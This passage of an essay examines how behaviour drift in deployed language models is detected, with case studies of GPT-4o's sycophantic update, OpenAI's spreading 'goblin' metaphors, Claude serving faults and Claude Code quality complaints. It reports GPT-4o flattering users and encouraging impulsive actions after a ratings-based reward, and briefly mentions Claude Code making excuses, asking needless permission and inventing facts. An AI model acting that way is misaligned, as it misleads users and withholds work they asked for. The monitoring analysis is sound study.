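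The figures above come from a revised version of the study, which added 500 composite numbers. This only partly answers the objection, because Chen's team drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 82% of composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could get most of them right by checking a few small factors. The essay's test left out every number with a factor below 30, so this shortcut didn't work. Both results make sense if the June version had stopped writing out the checks, which is a real change in behaviour but weak evidence of lost ability. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

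Answer length was the clearest signal. Sending the same 50 questions to both versions and counting the characters in the answers would almost certainly have revealed the change, whatever the mix of primes and composites. Determining whether the change did any harm required a balanced set of questions with known answers.

### A reward from users' ratings

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

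This can happen even when no individual scorer has changed. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points below an honest one on the main reward but 1 point above it on predicted user ratings. With only the main reward, training favours the honest answer. If the ratings get a quarter of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher by $0.25\times1-0.75\times0.3=0.025$. Scoring pairs of honest and flattering answers with the combined reward would reveal this reversal before training started, whereas scoring an anchor set separately with each reward model would miss it because both give the same scores as before.

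OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive user signals, and later said that this decision was wrong.

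The A/B test was probably a poor check on this update. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward had trained the model to earn those same ratings, so a good result partly showed that training had worked.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could tell from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

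A test aimed at sycophancy could probably have caught the problem before launch. It would give the model prompts describing a bad plan or a mistaken belief and count how often the model endorsed it. If that rate had doubled from 10% to 20%, the betting test described earlier would have needed roughly 70 answers to detect the increase. A general two-sample test would also have found a difference, but it would find one after every intended update. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

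Outside auditors can also run this kind of test. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another language model playing a user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Two research assistants graded every answer. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface, so a monitor that uses only the API may not measure what most users get.

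Kirgis and colleagues tested the same ChatGPT-5 API endpoint two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed, although its name, which ends in "latest", had not changed. The study used only 14 opening prompts, and the two graders' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of 0.41, so its method is better for detecting large changes like this one than small ones.

### How the goblins spread

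OpenAI took months to explain a much less harmful habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI was checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include them. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%.

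OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time. After users and employees noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, it looked at where the mentions came from. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. The rate per response was therefore

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere. If there was one mention per 10,000 responses overall, there was one per 375 Nerdy responses and one per 29,000 others.

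The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of this. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also spread to other conversations. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the style had transferred from conversations with the prompt to those without it, and that reused outputs could then have strengthened it. Reinforcement learning made creature words more common in the model's answers. Some of those answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning,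 which made the next model more likely to use the words before its own reinforcement learning began.

Suppose reinforcement learning multiplies a word's frequency by 1.5 in each generation of models. The frequency always ends at 1.5 times the original if every generation starts from fine-tuning data without the habit, but it reaches 5.1 times after four generations if each starts where the last finished. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It hasn't published an estimate of how much of the increase came from reuse and how much from direct transfer.

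OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after first seeing the pattern. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress these mentions.

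KL is a poor way to find rare habits like this one. If mentions had risen from 1 to 2.75 per 10,000 answers, the increase would have added only about 0.0001 nats per answer to the KL. The feedback loop makes detection harder, because a reference model fine-tuned on reused outputs already has the habit, so the policy has barely moved relative to it. A comparison with a model from several generations earlier would include the whole increase.

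Counting words would probably have worked much better. At the same illustrative rates, 500,000 answers from each version would usually be enough to detect the rise, even after correcting for testing 50,000 words. But a new model uses many words more or less often for good reasons, so the test would produce a long list of changes. Sorting the list by how unevenly each word is spread across personalities would have put "goblin" near the top. OpenAI could also have run its reward comparison during training on every common word, not just words someone already suspected. That might have revealed the cause before release, though a person would still have had to decide which favoured words were a problem.

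### Worse answers from the same weights

Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse without any retraining. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that users began reporting problems in early August, but that the reports were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

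One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It started on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, and it peaked at 16% for an hour on August 31.

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests hardly changes average accuracy. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly on the right server and 50% on the wrong one, sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong server lowers its average from 80% to 79.76%.

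| Share of requests misrouted | Overall accuracy | Answers needed per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | |
| 0.8% | 79.8% | 213,000 |
| 16% | 75.2% | 530 |

The last column gives the sample size at which the expected drop just reaches the 5% significance limit. If the operator compares the two types of server directly, about 20 answers from each are enough, because the affected answers are no longer mixed with healthy ones. Labelling each answer with the server that produced it would therefore probably have helped more than a larger benchmark. The test questions also have to pass through the production routing system, or they won't reach the wrong server. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

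The fault also affected people unevenly, which the average did not show. Once a request went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one misrouted message. Some of them got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual, which made the public reports seem contradictory.

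Another fault, introduced on August 25, occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. The remaining fault was in an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. An older workaround had hidden this problem until August 26, when Anthropic removed the workaround because the company believed it had fixed the cause.

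Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

Rescoring the answers with a separate, trusted copy of the model might have revealed both token faults much sooner. One Thai word barely changes a long answer's average score, so the monitor would also have to record each answer's least likely token. The dropped-token fault appeared intermittently, depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on, so sending the same prompt again might not have reproduced it, but the stored answer would still have contained the unlikely token. A program could rescore the answers without an engineer reading the conversations, and Anthropic could avoid the privacy issue altogether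 by using test prompts. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex that autumn. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), neither employees' own use nor the main product metrics had immediately shown a problem. The team checked whether the number of users who came back each hour was related to details such as software version and hardware. This analysis and separate evaluations on each type of hardware pointed to slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI removed. The team also found a sampling fault that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions.

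The investigation found no single large cause, but part of the explanation was a change in how people used Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window, Codex replaces it with a summary, and a growing share of sessions had reached that point. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. As in the earlier example with coding and chat prompts, the mix of usage had changed.

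### Changes to Claude Code

From March 2026, Claude Code users again complained that the product had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the model. The changes did not affect direct use of the API.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. The change was deliberate, so it isn't drift in the narrow sense. Anthropic had misjudged how users would feel about the trade-off, and it restored the higher setting on April 7. Kaplan recommends reporting the reasoning setting with every behavioural measurement, since operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money.

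The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests didn't catch the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had two of its own models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

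A log of server costs might have revealed this bug sooner than any test of answer quality. Clearing the reasoning also made the server reprocess text it would normally have read from a cache, and Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too quickly. The share of text read from the cache should therefore have dropped in resumed sessions from March 26. An overall average might have hidden the drop, but a separate chart for sessions idle for over an hour would probably have shown it.

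Finally, on April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points on a test with a normal score of 75%, two independent samples would each need about 1,600 tasks for the drop to be significant at the 5% level. Running the same tasks with and without the instruction would reduce that number. Monitoring answer length would not have helped detect the problem, since Anthropic wanted shorter answers.

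### One user's session logs

On April 2, three weeks before Anthropic published its explanation, Stella Laurenzo filed a detailed complaint on GitHub about Claude Code, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) posted the text of the audit in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude had written the audit from the logs of 6,852 sessions, which contained 234,760 tool calls, the actions in which Claude reads or edits a file or runs a program.

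| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These signals are useful because they don't require anyone to judge the quality of the code. A program can count reads and edits, and an interruption usually means the user saw something going wrong.

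The audit's explanation is less certain. It linked the decline to a header that hid Claude's reasoning from users and had spread to all the logged sessions within about a week in March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that the header changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned. He added that the absence of reasoning from the stored logs had probably influenced the analysis.

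The audit had also estimated the amount of hidden reasoning from the length of a signature attached to each block. Where both were visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. The estimated median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. Cherny named two changes that would have affected reasoning length. On February 9, the new Opus 4.6 model began setting its own reasoning length, and in early March the default effort dropped to medium.

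InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the reported symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, though not every claim has been verified. But the audit's count of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the earliest of those changes, so they can't explain most of the decline in that measure. The February switch to self-chosen reasoning and the arrival of a new model fit the timing better.

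In a later comment on another user's sessions, bcherny reported that the model seemed to reason too little on certain turns. The turns with invented facts had no reasoning, even at high effort, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. Anthropic was still investigating then, and it didn't list this among the causes in its public explanation in April. The share of turns with no reasoning would be easy to monitor, and a rise in it might not show up in the average amount of reasoning.

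The audit has other weaknesses. The user ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February and more than five in March, spread over ten projects, so the tasks changed along with the software. The audit also reports that a script for catching excuses and unnecessary requests for permission was triggered 173 times in 17 days after March 8 and never before. But the user had chosen the script's phrases from incidents in the bad period, so fewer matches were to be expected in the earlier period. Replaying a fixed set of old tasks every week would have separated changes in Claude Code from changes in the work.

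### How long each problem lasted

| Problem | Began | Main fix or withdrawal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Apr 24, 2025 | Apr 28–29 | 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Aug 5, 2025 | Sep 4 | 30 days |
| Claude's stray characters | Aug 25, 2025 | Sep 2 | 8 days |
| Claude's dropped tokens | Aug 26, 2025 | Sep 4–12 | 9–17 days |
| Goblins | Seen Nov 2025 | Mid-Mar 2026 | About 4 months |
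| Claude Code's lower effort | Mar 4, 2026 | Apr 7 | 34 days |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | Mar 26, 2026 | Apr 10 | 15 days |
| Claude Code's word limits | Apr 16, 2026 | Apr 20 | 4 days |

Visibility only partly explains how long each problem lasted. Users noticed the lower effort setting soon after March 4, but Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find. Engineers caught the word limits quickly because they were already investigating other complaints. The routing fault lasted a month partly because it affected few requests at first.

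Published cases also over-represent drift that users noticed. Suppose a company's systems drift 100 times. Its monitors catch 60 cases before release, users notice 10 of the others, and nobody notices the remaining 30. If the company explains only the cases that caused public complaints, users will have found the drift first in every published case, even though the monitors caught six times as many. The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic therefore can't show how often automatic monitoring works.

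Users are also more likely to report symptoms that are easy to recognize. A goblin or a Thai word in an English answer is obviously odd, while a small rise in wrong drug doses might produce no complaints because few users would know the right dose. Complaints can also increase when nothing has changed. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* mentions a common explanation, that people notice more of a model's limitations as they use it more.

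Outside testing suggests that other changes go unexplained, such as the 37 that Chauvin and colleagues suspected in commercial endpoints but couldn't verify.
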